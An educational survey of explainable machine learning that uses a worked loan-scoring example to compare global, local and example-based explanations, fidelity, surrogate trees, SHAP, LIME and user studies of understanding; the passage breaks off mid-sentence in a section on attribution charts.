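# Global, local and example-based explanations of machine learning models: which do people understand best?

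## What are global, local and example-based explanations, and what counts as understanding them?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to help people understand how machine learning models arrive at their outputs. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. Lenders use such models to score loan applications and hospitals use them to estimate risk, but many of the models are too large for anyone to read. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs, a local explanation accounts for one particular prediction, and an example-based explanation shows cases instead of weights or rules. Experiments can test which kind people understand best, but the results depend a good deal on what the experimenter counts as understanding.

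### One model, explained three ways

Suppose a lender uses a model small enough to print on one line:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years in current job

The model approves a loan when the score is 20 or more. Income, missed payments and years in the job are its features, the information it uses about each applicant. Its prediction, or output, is the decision to approve or refuse. The numbers 0.5, −10 and 2 are its weights. A learning algorithm would normally set them from training data, here the records of past borrowers. Each record includes whether the borrower repaid, which is the true label. The model can get this label wrong, as some of the people it refuses would have repaid.

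Applicant A earns 40 thousand, has missed one payment and has spent three years in the same job. The score is 20 − 10 + 6 = 16, so the model refuses. The lender could explain this to A in any of these ways:

- Global: "The model gives half a point per thousand of income and two points per year in the job, takes off ten points per missed payment, and approves at 20."
- Local: "Your income brought you 20 points and your time in the job 6, but your missed payment cost you 10, which left you four points short."
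- Example-based: "The model also refused someone who earned 42 thousand, had missed one payment and had spent two years in the job."

The local sentence is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest that global knowledge matters most when the goal is scientific understanding or detecting bias, and local knowledge when someone needs a specific decision justified, such as the rejection of a loan application.

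The three forms can overlap. "Global" and "local" describe an explanation's scope, while "example-based" describes its format, so an example can have either scope. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that draw their examples from the training data, treats a case's nearest neighbours as a local explanation. These are the training cases closest to it, like the refused applicant above. Prototypes, which are cases that represent a group, can be global. The lender might show a typical approved applicant (60 thousand, no missed payments, five years) beside a typical refused one (30 thousand, two missed payments, one year) to give a rough picture of the whole model. However, Poché and colleagues point out that most methods pick prototypes without using the model, in which case the pair would give an overview of the dataset instead. *Towards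 Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) also lists example-based methods under both scopes. Counterfactual examples, such as applicant A with a clean payment record and a score of 26, are cases too, but each concerns a single prediction.

This overlap complicates comparisons. An experiment that compares a list of rules for the whole model with the nearest neighbours of one applicant changes both scope and format, so either could cause a difference in the results.

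### Models that explain themselves, and explanations added afterwards

The loan formula needs no separate global explanation, since reading it is enough. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls such a model transparent. The strictest form of transparency, which he calls simulatability, means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Later experimenters mostly use "simulatability" to mean how well a person can predict a model's outputs, whether or not they could reproduce the calculation. However, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines the term in nearly the same way as Lipton, and its experiments limit the depth of decision trees so that a person can follow them.

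The cap is there because no family of models is readable at every size. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that the total size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of the path from its root to any one leaf. A reader may therefore easily follow the local explanation for one applicant, which is a short path through the tree, even when the whole tree is too large for anyone to understand as a global explanation.

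Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that has a million weights. Printing the weights wouldn't explain its decisions, so any explanation has to come afterwards, or "post hoc". The lender can record the network's decisions on many applicants and fit a surrogate model, such as a small tree, that imitates them. The surrogate can cover all applicants or only those who resemble applicant A. LIME, a widely used method for local explanations, does the latter by fitting a short linear formula around one input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for the main objection, which is that post-hoc explanations only approximate the true computation and can mislead.

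Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. The surrogate rule "refuse anyone who has missed a payment" matches the model's decision on applicant A, but not on an applicant with 60 thousand in income, one missed payment and three years in the job, who scores 26 and gets the loan. A simple measure of the rule's fidelity is the share of applicants for whom it gives the same decision as the model. Feature attributions are harder to score. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses "correctness" and "faithfulness" for the same property, describes two approaches. Researchers can remove or alter the features that the attribution ranks highest and see whether the prediction gets worse, or they can build artificial data in which they know where the deciding feature lies and measure how much of it the attribution covers. The two approaches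 can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

A surrogate can have high fidelity even when the model is wrong, because it can copy the model's mistakes exactly. Fidelity also describes only the explanation, not whether a reader has understood anything from it.

### How researchers test understanding

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) acknowledges that the field has no uniform definition of understanding. It instead uses an account by Speith and colleagues, in which a person understands something if they have one or more of the abilities that go with understanding it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) points out that knowing why a model made one prediction may be a different kind of understanding from knowing the model as a whole. Experimenters deal with these difficulties by choosing an ability and testing for it.

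The most common test is forward simulation, in which people see an input and predict the model's output. A question about the loan model might describe applicant C, who earns 50 thousand, has missed one payment and has been in the job for two years. C scores 19 points, so the right answer is "refuse". Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that people should predict what the model does "regardless of the true output", so whether C would repay doesn't matter.

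In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output for a changed version of the input. For example, they might be told that the model refused applicant A and asked whether it would still refuse if A had two more years in the job. The correct answer is no, because A's score would reach exactly 20. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a harder task, in which people say what must change to get a desired output. Hase and Bansal asked for a prediction instead because that is easier to run at scale.

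A third task is to check a suggested output. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) call this verification and test it alongside the two kinds of simulation. Participants saw a set of written rules, some observations and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation fitted the rules. Researchers can also ask people to state the model's rule in their own words and compare their answer with the actual rule. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, lists several narrower tasks, including naming the features a model uses, saying whether a higher value of one feature raises the output, and spotting the cases where the model will be wrong.

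All of these measure demonstrated understanding. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand, which researchers measure by questionnaire. Some questionnaires ask people how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Hase and Bansal had people rate, from 1 to 7, whether an explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". Self-rating is still common. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports perceived understanding and perceived trust for 128 participants.

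### What the scores can miss

A forward simulation score can be high because the explanation reveals the answer. Anyone who reads "income +20, missed payment −10, job +6" can add the numbers to get 16 and answer "refuse" without learning anything that would help with the next applicant. LIME also displays the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases they had explained. In their own forward test, people studied 16 explained cases and then predicted different ones without looking back. This kept the explanations from revealing the test answers, but some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned, so a low score may reflect poor memory as much as poor understanding.

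People can also predict a model's output well by guessing the true label. One of the models that Hase and Bansal used predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right about 83 percent of the time. Someone who knew everyone's real income but nothing about the model would therefore have predicted its output correctly about 83 percent of the time. To correct for this, Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half, which lowers that person's score to 50 percent. However, the scores then no longer show how well people would do on ordinary cases, where the model errs less often.

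Other researchers design tasks where prior knowledge can't help. Lage and colleagues had participants recommend meals and medicines for aliens, since nobody has intuitions about aliens' tastes or illnesses. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and kept them in view, so the tasks test whether people can apply a set of rules, but not whether they would come to understand a trained model correctly.

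Counterfactual simulation has a weakness when explanations are in ordinary language, because readers may disagree about what an explanation implies. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators read an explanation that compared the lifespans of other animals, then considered the question "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought the explanation implied an answer because it showed the method of comparing lifespans, while others disagreed because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. The researchers told annotators to predict an output only when the explanation logically entailed one. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every case, so that an explanation method could not look good by covering only a few. Accuracy figures from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

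Verifying a suggested output is easier than predicting one, because guessing yes or no will often succeed and the suggestion shows the reader where to look. Stating the rule is harder, and people who have learned something they cannot put into words may fail. In a study by Baer and colleagues, 23 participants given fully correct explanations predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions correctly, but only 12 of them named the right pattern. Some of the others may have known the rule but been unable to state it, while some may have had a useful habit and no idea of the rule. A single written answer cannot distinguish the two. The task also requires researchers to know the true rule, which they usually do not for a large neural network.

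Even a perfect simulation score doesn't prove that a person understands the model. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that a person can replicate a process without understanding what lies behind it. For example, a clerk with a calculator could score every loan applicant correctly without knowing why one missed payment outweighs nearly 20 thousand in income.

People who rate their own understanding can be wrong about what they know. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this in *Beyond Satisfaction* with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but add no information, and people found them as satisfying as useful ones. Ratings can show whether people feel informed, but they are poor evidence that people could predict the model's output.

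### The measure, the reader and the baseline

A score also needs something to stand against. If people predict the loan model correctly 70 percent of the time after reading an explanation, the explanation may have done a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how they would have done without it. Hase and Bansal had each person predict the same cases twice, before and after seeing explanations, and counted only the difference:

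gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes the same difference with a trained program in place of the person. This is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanation. Another baseline, a group that reads placebic text, shows whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence. Baer and colleagues gave every group an explanation and varied its fidelity, so their experiment can show how much harm errors in an explanation do, but not whether a correct explanation is better than none.

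People differ in what they want to understand. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between the true label, the model's output and the model's error, which occurs when the output differs from the true label. A loan officer mainly wants to know who will repay. A rejected applicant may care more about how the model decides and whether it made a mistake worth appealing, while an auditor checks the model's decisions and errors against the law. Time also matters. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), brief explanations were better for forward simulation only when people were under time pressure.

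Applicant A, who has a minute to spare and one refusal to contest, may need only the sentence about the missed payment. An auditor who has to predict the next thousand decisions would get little use from it. Lipton asked that every claim about interpretability specify a definition. Likewise, the claim that people understand global explanations better than local ones is neither true nor false until we specify the task, the people and what they could already do without an explanation.

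## What can people learn from a global summary of a model?

One test of a global summary is whether a reader can use it to predict the model's decision on a new case. The loan formula passes easily. Suppose a new applicant earns 60 thousand, has missed two payments and has spent four years in the same job. Anyone who has the three weights and the cut-off of 20 can work out the score:

0.5 × 60 − 10 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 30 − 20 + 8 = 18

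The model rejects the application. The reader can also use the weights to work out what would have changed the decision. With one missed payment instead of two, the applicant would score 28 and get the loan. An income of 64 thousand would have been enough too. For every applicant, one missed payment lowers the score as much as a 20 thousand drop in income.

Most global summaries allow less than this. Some leave out the numbers needed to work out a prediction, and others describe a simpler model than the one the lender uses.

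### Weights, curves, trees and rules

A linear model like the loan formula has one weight per feature, and that weight is the same at every value of the feature, so the tenth year in a job earns as many points as the first. A feature with a large weight isn't necessarily important, because weights depend on units. If the lender recorded income in single units of currency instead of thousands, the weight for income would shrink from 0.5 to 0.0005, but every decision would stay the same.

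An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

score = f(income) + g(missed payments) + h(years in job)

To predict a decision, the reader finds the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds the heights. The curve for years in the job might rise by two points a year for five years and then go flat. Someone with twelve years in the job would get 10 points from it, compared with 24 from the linear formula. Upadhya and Cohen (2025) explain in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* that a reader can look at each curve separately and still see exactly what the model learned about that feature. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, shown as heatmaps, which the reader has to consult as well as the curves.

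A decision tree asks a series of questions, and each answer leads to another question or to a decision. A small tree for loans might work like this:

- If the applicant has missed no payments, approve when income is at least 35 thousand.
- If the applicant has missed one or more, approve when income is at least 55 thousand.

A reader of a decision tree follows one path and does no arithmetic. However, when a feature has a gradual or wavy effect, a tree has to split on it repeatedly. Upadhya and Cohen give a toy dataset on which an ordinary tree needs six branching points, with up to four on a single path. Their own trees use a curve at each branching point instead of a single threshold, and needed only two. Across a range of real datasets, their trees were smaller than ordinary ones and performed better. Readers of these trees have fewer steps to follow but must interpret a curve at each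 one, and only a test with people could settle whether that is easier.

Rules are mainly arranged in two ways. In a decision list, the rules form a chain of "if" and "else if", and the model uses the first one that fits. In a decision set, each rule applies independently, so the order doesn't matter. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, argue that lists look simpler than they are. Their example is a medical list whose third rule predicts diabetes for patients aged 60 or over with a body mass index above some level. The rule applies only to patients who fit neither of the two rules above it, so readers have to check those rules too. The further down the list a rule is, the more earlier rules they have to rule out.

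A reader who has learned only the rules in a decision set cannot be sure of the model's output for every case. Some cases fit no rule, and others fit two rules that predict different things. The model then needs a default answer or a way to break ties, which happened between 14 and 22 percent of the time in the three datasets that Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec used.

### Plots and importance scores for opaque models

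Developers can describe a neural network's overall behaviour by changing its inputs and recording how its output changes on average, even though the network has no short list of weights or rules to print.

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average score changes with one feature. To make one for income, a developer takes the records of many past applicants, sets everyone's income to 40 thousand, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's scores. They then repeat this at 45 thousand, 50 thousand and so on, and join the averages into a line. If past applicants had on average one missed payment and three years in the job, the loan formula would give an average score of 16 at 40 thousand and 26 at 60 thousand, and the plot would be a straight line.

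For an additive model, a partial dependence plot has the same shape as the feature's own curve, but for other models it can mislead. For example, a network might use extra income to raise the scores of applicants with clean records and lower the scores of those with missed payments by the same amount. If the two groups are equally large, the effects cancel and the plot is flat, so a reader would wrongly conclude that income doesn't matter. Computing the plot can also create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the average includes the model's outputs for them.

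Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature. The developer first checks how often the model is right, then shuffles one column of the data so that each applicant gets someone else's value, and checks again. Suppose the lender's model is right 85 percent of the time, but only 70 percent after the developer shuffles missed payments, 76 percent after shuffling income instead, and 83 percent after shuffling years in the job. The drops are 15, 9 and 2 points, so the model relies most on missed payments, then income, then years in the job.

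Such a ranking is short and easy to remember, but a reader can't tell from it whether the applicant with 60 thousand, two missed payments and four years gets the loan. It doesn't show whether missed payments raise or lower the score, how much income makes up for one, or where the cut-off lies. If the lender had approved at 15 instead of 20, this applicant would have received the loan, yet the ranking could easily have been the same. A ranking is more useful for noticing that a model relies heavily on something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's postcode.

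### Rankings made by averaging local attributions

Many developers instead rank features by combining feature attributions. The software for SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averages the absolute values of each feature's attributions over all the training data and ranks the features by the result.

The average can misrepresent the typical case. Suppose a lender has ten past applicants with the same number of years in their jobs. Five earn 34 thousand and five earn 66 thousand. Nine have never missed a payment and one has missed five. Compared with the average applicant, income moves everyone's score up or down by 8 points. A clean record adds 5 points for nine of the applicants, and the missed payments take 45 points off the other's score. Ignoring signs, the average effect is 8 points for income and 9 for missed payments, so missed payments rank first even though income affects the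 score more for nine of the ten applicants.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (*Summarize with Caution*, 2021) found the same thing in a model trained on US census data to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by the usual average but were among the three most influential features for only 20 percent of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower average (0.43, against 0.73 for capital gains) but were in the top three for 34 percent.

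Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers in 2020 and found that all of them used these averaged rankings somewhere in their work. They used them to check that a model relied on sensible features, to decide what to examine more closely and to explain the model to other people. Several already knew that the average could be a problem. Seven of the ten then took part in a second study, in which they examined a model with the usual ranking and described what it had learned. Afterwards they saw three more rankings:

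- By range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attribution. This picks out features that matter a great deal for at least a few cases.
- By typical range, which leaves out the top and bottom 5 percent of attributions, so that a few extreme cases can't decide the result.
- By how often the feature is among the three most influential for a single prediction.

When they had only the usual ranking, most of the developers explained the model mainly by the few top-ranked features. The extra rankings made them less sure, and one said they were now "not sure which one to trust". Five of the seven looked for features whose position changed between rankings, and one of them found outliers in the capital gains data this way. Another noticed a group of patients in a medical dataset with diastolic blood pressure below 20. Such readings are hardly possible in a living person and probably meant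 missing or mistyped values.

Both versions included plots of every feature's attributions across the whole dataset. A patient reader could have inferred much of what the new rankings showed from these plots, but most developers didn't, so their earlier confidence didn't come from a lack of information. They also doubted that they would have time to compare four rankings at work. The study shows that developers felt less certain and found some real problems in the data, but it didn't test whether they could predict the models' outputs any better. Another limit is that everyone saw the single ranking first.

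### Fitting a surrogate tree

Developers fit a surrogate tree to the opaque model's outputs instead of the true labels. If f is the opaque model and g is a candidate tree, they want the tree that makes this number as small as possible:

disagreement = (number of inputs where g(x) ≠ f(x)) ÷ (total number of inputs)

The tree also has to stay below some size limit so that people can read it. Its fidelity is 1 − disagreement. Developers should compute fidelity on inputs that they didn't use for fitting, since a tree can memorise the ones they did use.

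The two-question loan tree above could serve as a surrogate for the loan formula. It agrees with the formula on applicants A and C and on the applicant with 60 thousand, one missed payment and three years in the job, but it approves the new applicant with two missed payments, whom the formula refuses. Its fidelity on these four people is 75 percent. Someone who learned the tree perfectly and used it to predict the formula's decisions would be right about only three of them.

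Finding the best possible decision tree takes too long on large datasets, so the usual algorithm chooses one question at a time. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) gives an example in which a bank lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins a month. Half of the six elves and half of the four ogres earn more than that, so the bank approves three creatures and refuses seven.

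The algorithm looks for the question that best separates approvals from refusals. It measures how mixed a group is with the Gini index:

Gini = 1 − (share approved)² − (share refused)²

The Gini index is 0 when everyone in the group gets the same decision and 0.5 when the group is evenly split. For all ten creatures it is 1 − 0.09 − 0.49 = 0.42. Splitting them by salary gives a low-paid group of five, all refused (0), and a high-paid group of five with three approvals (0.48). The average, weighted by group size, is 0.24. Splitting them by species gives four ogres, all refused (0), and six elves with three approvals (0.5), for a weighted average of 0.30. Salary gives the lower average, so the algorithm splits by salary first and species second.

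Now suppose a regulator limits the tree to one question to keep it simple. The surrogate becomes "approve anyone who earns more than 10 coins", which matches the bank's decision for eight creatures out of ten. This gives it a fidelity of 80 percent, but the tree doesn't show that the bank refuses every ogre. Its fidelity is 100 percent for elves and 50 percent for ogres, so anyone who thought to check each species separately would have found the problem.

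Wilhelm and Zweig prove that this can happen beyond the tiny example. In their setting, a bank that chooses which applicants go into the data can push the question about species below any depth limit the regulator sets. A shorter tree is easier to read but lets the bank hide more.

Higher fidelity doesn't fully solve this. A surrogate could use postcode where the model uses ethnicity and still match nearly every decision if the two are closely related. *How do I fool you?* (2019) warns that a high-fidelity explanation may not reflect a model's biases, and its user study found that misleading explanations could manipulate domain experts' trust in a model.

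Some methods are designed to balance fidelity and readability during fitting instead of imposing a size limit beforehand. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, fit a small number of compact decision sets to the opaque model's outputs, using one objective that rewards both fidelity and readability. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) also aim for unambiguity, so that each set covers a clearly defined group of cases. However, the formula for readability is the researchers' guess about what people find easy, so it needs testing with actual readers.

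### Do tables, trees or rules work best?

In an early experiment on format, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, which test a weighted combination of features rather than a single feature. People used these formats to solve problems, and did significantly better on accuracy, speed and confidence with decision tables than with the others. They also voted decision tables the easiest to use, so perceived and demonstrated understanding agreed in this study, as they often do not.

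*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), which sets out the design for a later survey, describes an experiment in which people found it much harder to answer logical questions about a model, such as whether it supports a general statement, than to classify a new case. The participants had little experience with such models. Someone who can look up one applicant in a table hasn't necessarily grasped the overall pattern. The paper also cites an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson in which trees proved more comprehensible than rules.

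Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec tested more directly whether people understood a model's overall patterns. They recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford and gave each one either a decision set or a decision list, both learned from the same medical records. The students wrote two descriptions of the patients the model would diagnose with a particular disease. They also answered ten true-or-false questions about whether some facts about a patient were enough to be certain of a diagnosis. Two evaluators marked the descriptions and left out any they disagreed on.

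| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that were correct | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |
| True-or-false answers that were correct | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Students with the list often described a rule as though the rules above it didn't exist, which fits the explanation that lists are hard because of their hidden negations. Guessing may have narrowed the gap on the true-or-false questions, but it helps little with writing a description.

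Different algorithms produced the two models, so they differed in more than format. The set had 12 rules with an average of 3.2 conditions each, while the list had 11 rules with an average of 8.5. Part of the difference in conditions comes from the list's "else if" structure, since the researchers counted the conditions of all earlier rules as well. The list also had no rule for two rare blood cancers that the set covered. Writing the same model in both forms would have made a cleaner experiment. The study also had no baseline group without any rules.

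Visual design seems to affect accuracy less than the negations in a decision list, which can lead readers to the wrong answer. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) varied how a set of rules looked on the page and found that some design choices strongly affected how efficiently people read the rules but had very little effect on whether they answered correctly.

### How much of the model should a summary cover?

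All these formats involve a trade-off between detail and simplicity. To study it, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, split fidelity into soundness, which is how truthful each piece of an explanation is, and completeness, which is how much of the system the explanation describes. For example, a one-question surrogate for a large model has low soundness, while an accurate account of only half the system has low completeness.

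The researchers built a music recommender that chose artists by finding listeners with similar taste and then chose songs using 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a computing background each listened to up to eight recommended songs and read explanations on paper. Everyone got a sheet on why the system had chosen each song and a list of the features it could use. The most complete versions also included a flow chart of the whole process. To vary soundness, the researchers based the song sheets on the actual 100 trees, on a single surrogate tree or on a surrogate with only one question. They scored each person's understanding by counting correct statements about the system, subtracting incorrect ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

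Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the most sound and most complete explanations. Highly sound but incomplete explanations led to some of the lowest scores. Most people who received explanations of medium soundness and medium completeness also had some of the lowest scores, although the researchers had expected that combination to work best. People who received the most complete explanations named an average of 5.5 features that the system used and 4.6 that it didn't, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for everyone else.

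The flow chart was the most global part of the material. Half of the people who referred to it described the recommendation process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. But people rarely looked at it and kept returning to the sheets about individual songs, perhaps because only those sheets changed during the session. All participants had a complete list of features, yet each of them at some point assumed that the system used something it had no access to, such as the singer's tone of voice.

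With four or five people in each group, one unusual participant could change the ranking. The scoring also favours people who talk more, as long as most of what they say is right. Because everyone received general and song-by-song explanations together, the results can't show what the flow chart contributed on its own.

Trust may be a poor sign of understanding. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who had the one-question surrogate along with the flow chart, one of whom couldn't see why the explanations kept mentioning loudness. Yet this group had the second-highest average score for understanding the recommender. People who had accurate song sheets but no flow chart trusted their explanations more, even though they understood the system less.

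## What can people learn from a local feature attribution?

Feature attributions, like the song sheets in the music study, explain one prediction at a time. Software can compute them for a model of any size. In experiments, people have used attributions well to work out the model's prediction for the case being explained, but they have often done much worse when applying what they learned to another case.

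### Dividing up the gap from the average

Suppose loan applicants on average earn 50 thousand, have 0.5 missed payments and have spent five years in the same job. The loan formula gives an applicant with these average values 25 − 5 + 10 = 30 points. Applicant A scores 16, so the gap to explain is −14 points.

| Feature | Average applicant | Applicant A | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 thousand | 40 thousand | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |
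| Missed payments | 0.5 | 1 | −10 × 0.5 = −5 |
| Years in job | 5 | 3 | 2 × (−2) = −4 |
| Total score | 30 | 16 | −14 |

The numbers in the last column are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, give the formula for feature i:

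φᵢ = sum, over every group S that leaves out i, of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features and |S| is the number in the group S. v(S) is the model's score for someone who has A's values for the features in S and the average applicant's values for the rest. The last bracket is the change in the score when feature i switches from the average value to A's. The factorial term is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S switch before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when feature i switches, taken over every order in which the features could switch.

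Shapley proved that only his formula meets four conditions at once: the contributions add up to the whole gap, interchangeable features get equal contributions, a feature that never changes the score gets zero, and a feature's contribution to the sum of two games is the sum of its contributions to each.

The order makes no difference for the loan formula, since 10 thousand less in income always lowers the score by 5 points. Suppose the lender changes the model so that each missed payment lowers the score by 20 points for anyone with less than two years in the job, and still by 10 for everyone else. Applicant D earns 60 thousand, has missed one payment and has been in the job for one year. D scores 30 − 20 + 2 = 12, which is 18 points below the average applicant.

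Missed payments take off 5 points if they switch before years in the job. They take off 10 if they switch afterwards, because the higher penalty already applies. The short time in the job takes off 13 points if it switches before missed payments and 18 if it switches after. Each of these two features comes before the other in half of the orders, so D's Shapley values are +5 for income, −7.5 for missed payments and −15.5 for years in the job. They add up to −18.

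The number of groups doubles with each extra feature, from eight with three features to more than a million with twenty. For most models, SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of groups, but it can calculate them quickly and exactly for collections of decision trees.

Attributions also depend on the reference point. Compared with someone who has zeros for all three features, applicant A gets +20 for income, −10 for the missed payment and +6 for years in the job. Compared with a typical approved applicant, who earns 60 thousand, has missed no payments and has been in the job for five years, A gets −10, −10 and −4. A's income is a strength in one explanation and a weakness in the other, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Both explanations are correct, because each compares A with a different person. A reader who doesn't know the reference point can't tell which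 comparison the numbers describe, which is one reason Sarpong and Commey want every study to report it.

Developers also have to choose what it means for a feature to be absent. If they replace features one by one with values from other people, they can create impossible applicants, as a partial dependence plot does. They can instead average the model's scores over people who share the values already switched, but then the attributions partly reflect which features tend to occur together in the data. The two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

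### LIME and image heatmaps

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. To fit its short linear formula around applicant A, a developer would:

1. Make many altered copies of A's record, such as one with an income of 42 thousand or one with two missed payments.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to A.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted scores, using few features.

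The last step looks for the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

sum over all copies z of [ closeness of z to A × (f(z) − g(z))² ] + penalty for complexity

In this expression, f(z) is the model's score for a copy and g(z) is the formula's score for it. Because the penalty discourages long formulas, a feature with a small effect may be left out of the formula, and the reader won't learn that it had any effect.

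If every copy has at least two years in the job, the fit gives weights close to 0.5, −10 and 2, even for the lender's changed model. But a copy of A with only one year in the job scores 20 − 20 + 2 = 2, while those weights predict 12. The more such copies LIME includes, and the more heavily it counts them, the further the fitted weights will move. The developer decides how close a copy has to be to count as "near", and that choice changes the explanation.

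In an image, every pixel is a feature, so developers usually show attributions as a heatmap laid over the picture. The simplest kind, often called a saliency map, colours each pixel by the size of its gradient:

φᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

The gradient for pixel i is how fast the model's score f changes when that pixel changes slightly. For the original loan formula, the gradients would be 0.5, 10 and 2 for every applicant, so they show what the score is sensitive to but not what set one applicant apart. A pixel can also matter a great deal but have a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off.

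Other methods are meant to give a clearer picture. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the actual image. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, where each position covers a larger area, so it highlights regions instead of single pixels. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score drops.

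These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a network's weights with random values and found that the heatmaps from guided backpropagation, another gradient method, looked much the same. A heatmap can therefore look sensible while showing very little about the model.

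### Applying one explanation to another case

Even an exact attribution can mislead a reader who applies it too widely. Applicant A lost 5 points for earning 10 thousand less than average, 5 for having half a missed payment more than average, and 4 for having spent two years fewer in the job. From these numbers, a careful reader can work out weights of 0.5 points per thousand of income, −10 per missed payment and 2 per year in the job. For applicant D, the reader would start at 30, add 5 for income, and subtract 5 for the missed payment and 8 for the short time in the job. The total is 22, so the reader would expect the lender to approve the loan. Under the changed model, however, D scores 12 and the lender refuses.

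Everything in A's attribution was true, but it doesn't show that the higher penalty exists, because A has three years in the job and the penalty never applied.

D's own attribution can also mislead D. With no missed payments, D would score 32 and get the loan. But the attribution gives −7.5 for missed payments, so D might think that a clean record would only raise the score from 12 to 19.5, just short of the cut-off. The −7.5 is relative to someone who has missed half a payment, and is the average of a case where the higher penalty applies and one where it doesn't. It is a fair share of the gap, but it doesn't predict what would happen if D's record changed.

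In a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues, people drew conclusions about a model's global behaviour from local attributions and overestimated how well they understood it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) cites this study and tests more generally whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. The researchers showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease. For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", but the explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them.

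None of the four explanations was a local feature attribution, but one was a local chart of how a person's predicted risk changed as two measurements varied. 85 percent of people correctly judged statements about what the chart showed. But many also concluded that these two measurements were the most influential for that person, which the chart couldn't support because it held all the other measurements constant. People made a similar mistake with a global importance ranking, which showed how much the model relied on each measurement. They took it to show whether a higher value would raise the risk.

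People noticed missing information most often with counterfactual examples, but even then only 39 percent answered correctly. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but people chose it fewer than two times on average. People who misread the importance ranking were significantly more confident than those who noticed what was missing. The quiz may exaggerate the problem, because people asked to judge a statement tend to assume that it has an answer. Still, people most often misread the local chart and the ranking, which were among the explanations they understood best.

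### How people read attribution charts

Bar charts are a common way to show attributions for tabular data. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two designs. The attribution chart had red bars for features that pushed the model towards one label and blue bars for those that pushed it towards the other. The importance chart showed only how strongly features supported the prediction, in a single colour, so readers couldn't see which label the bars favoured.

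The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's output. Everyone who had the red and blue bars used them in the same way, by judging which colour had the larger total. Students with the importance chart used several strategies:

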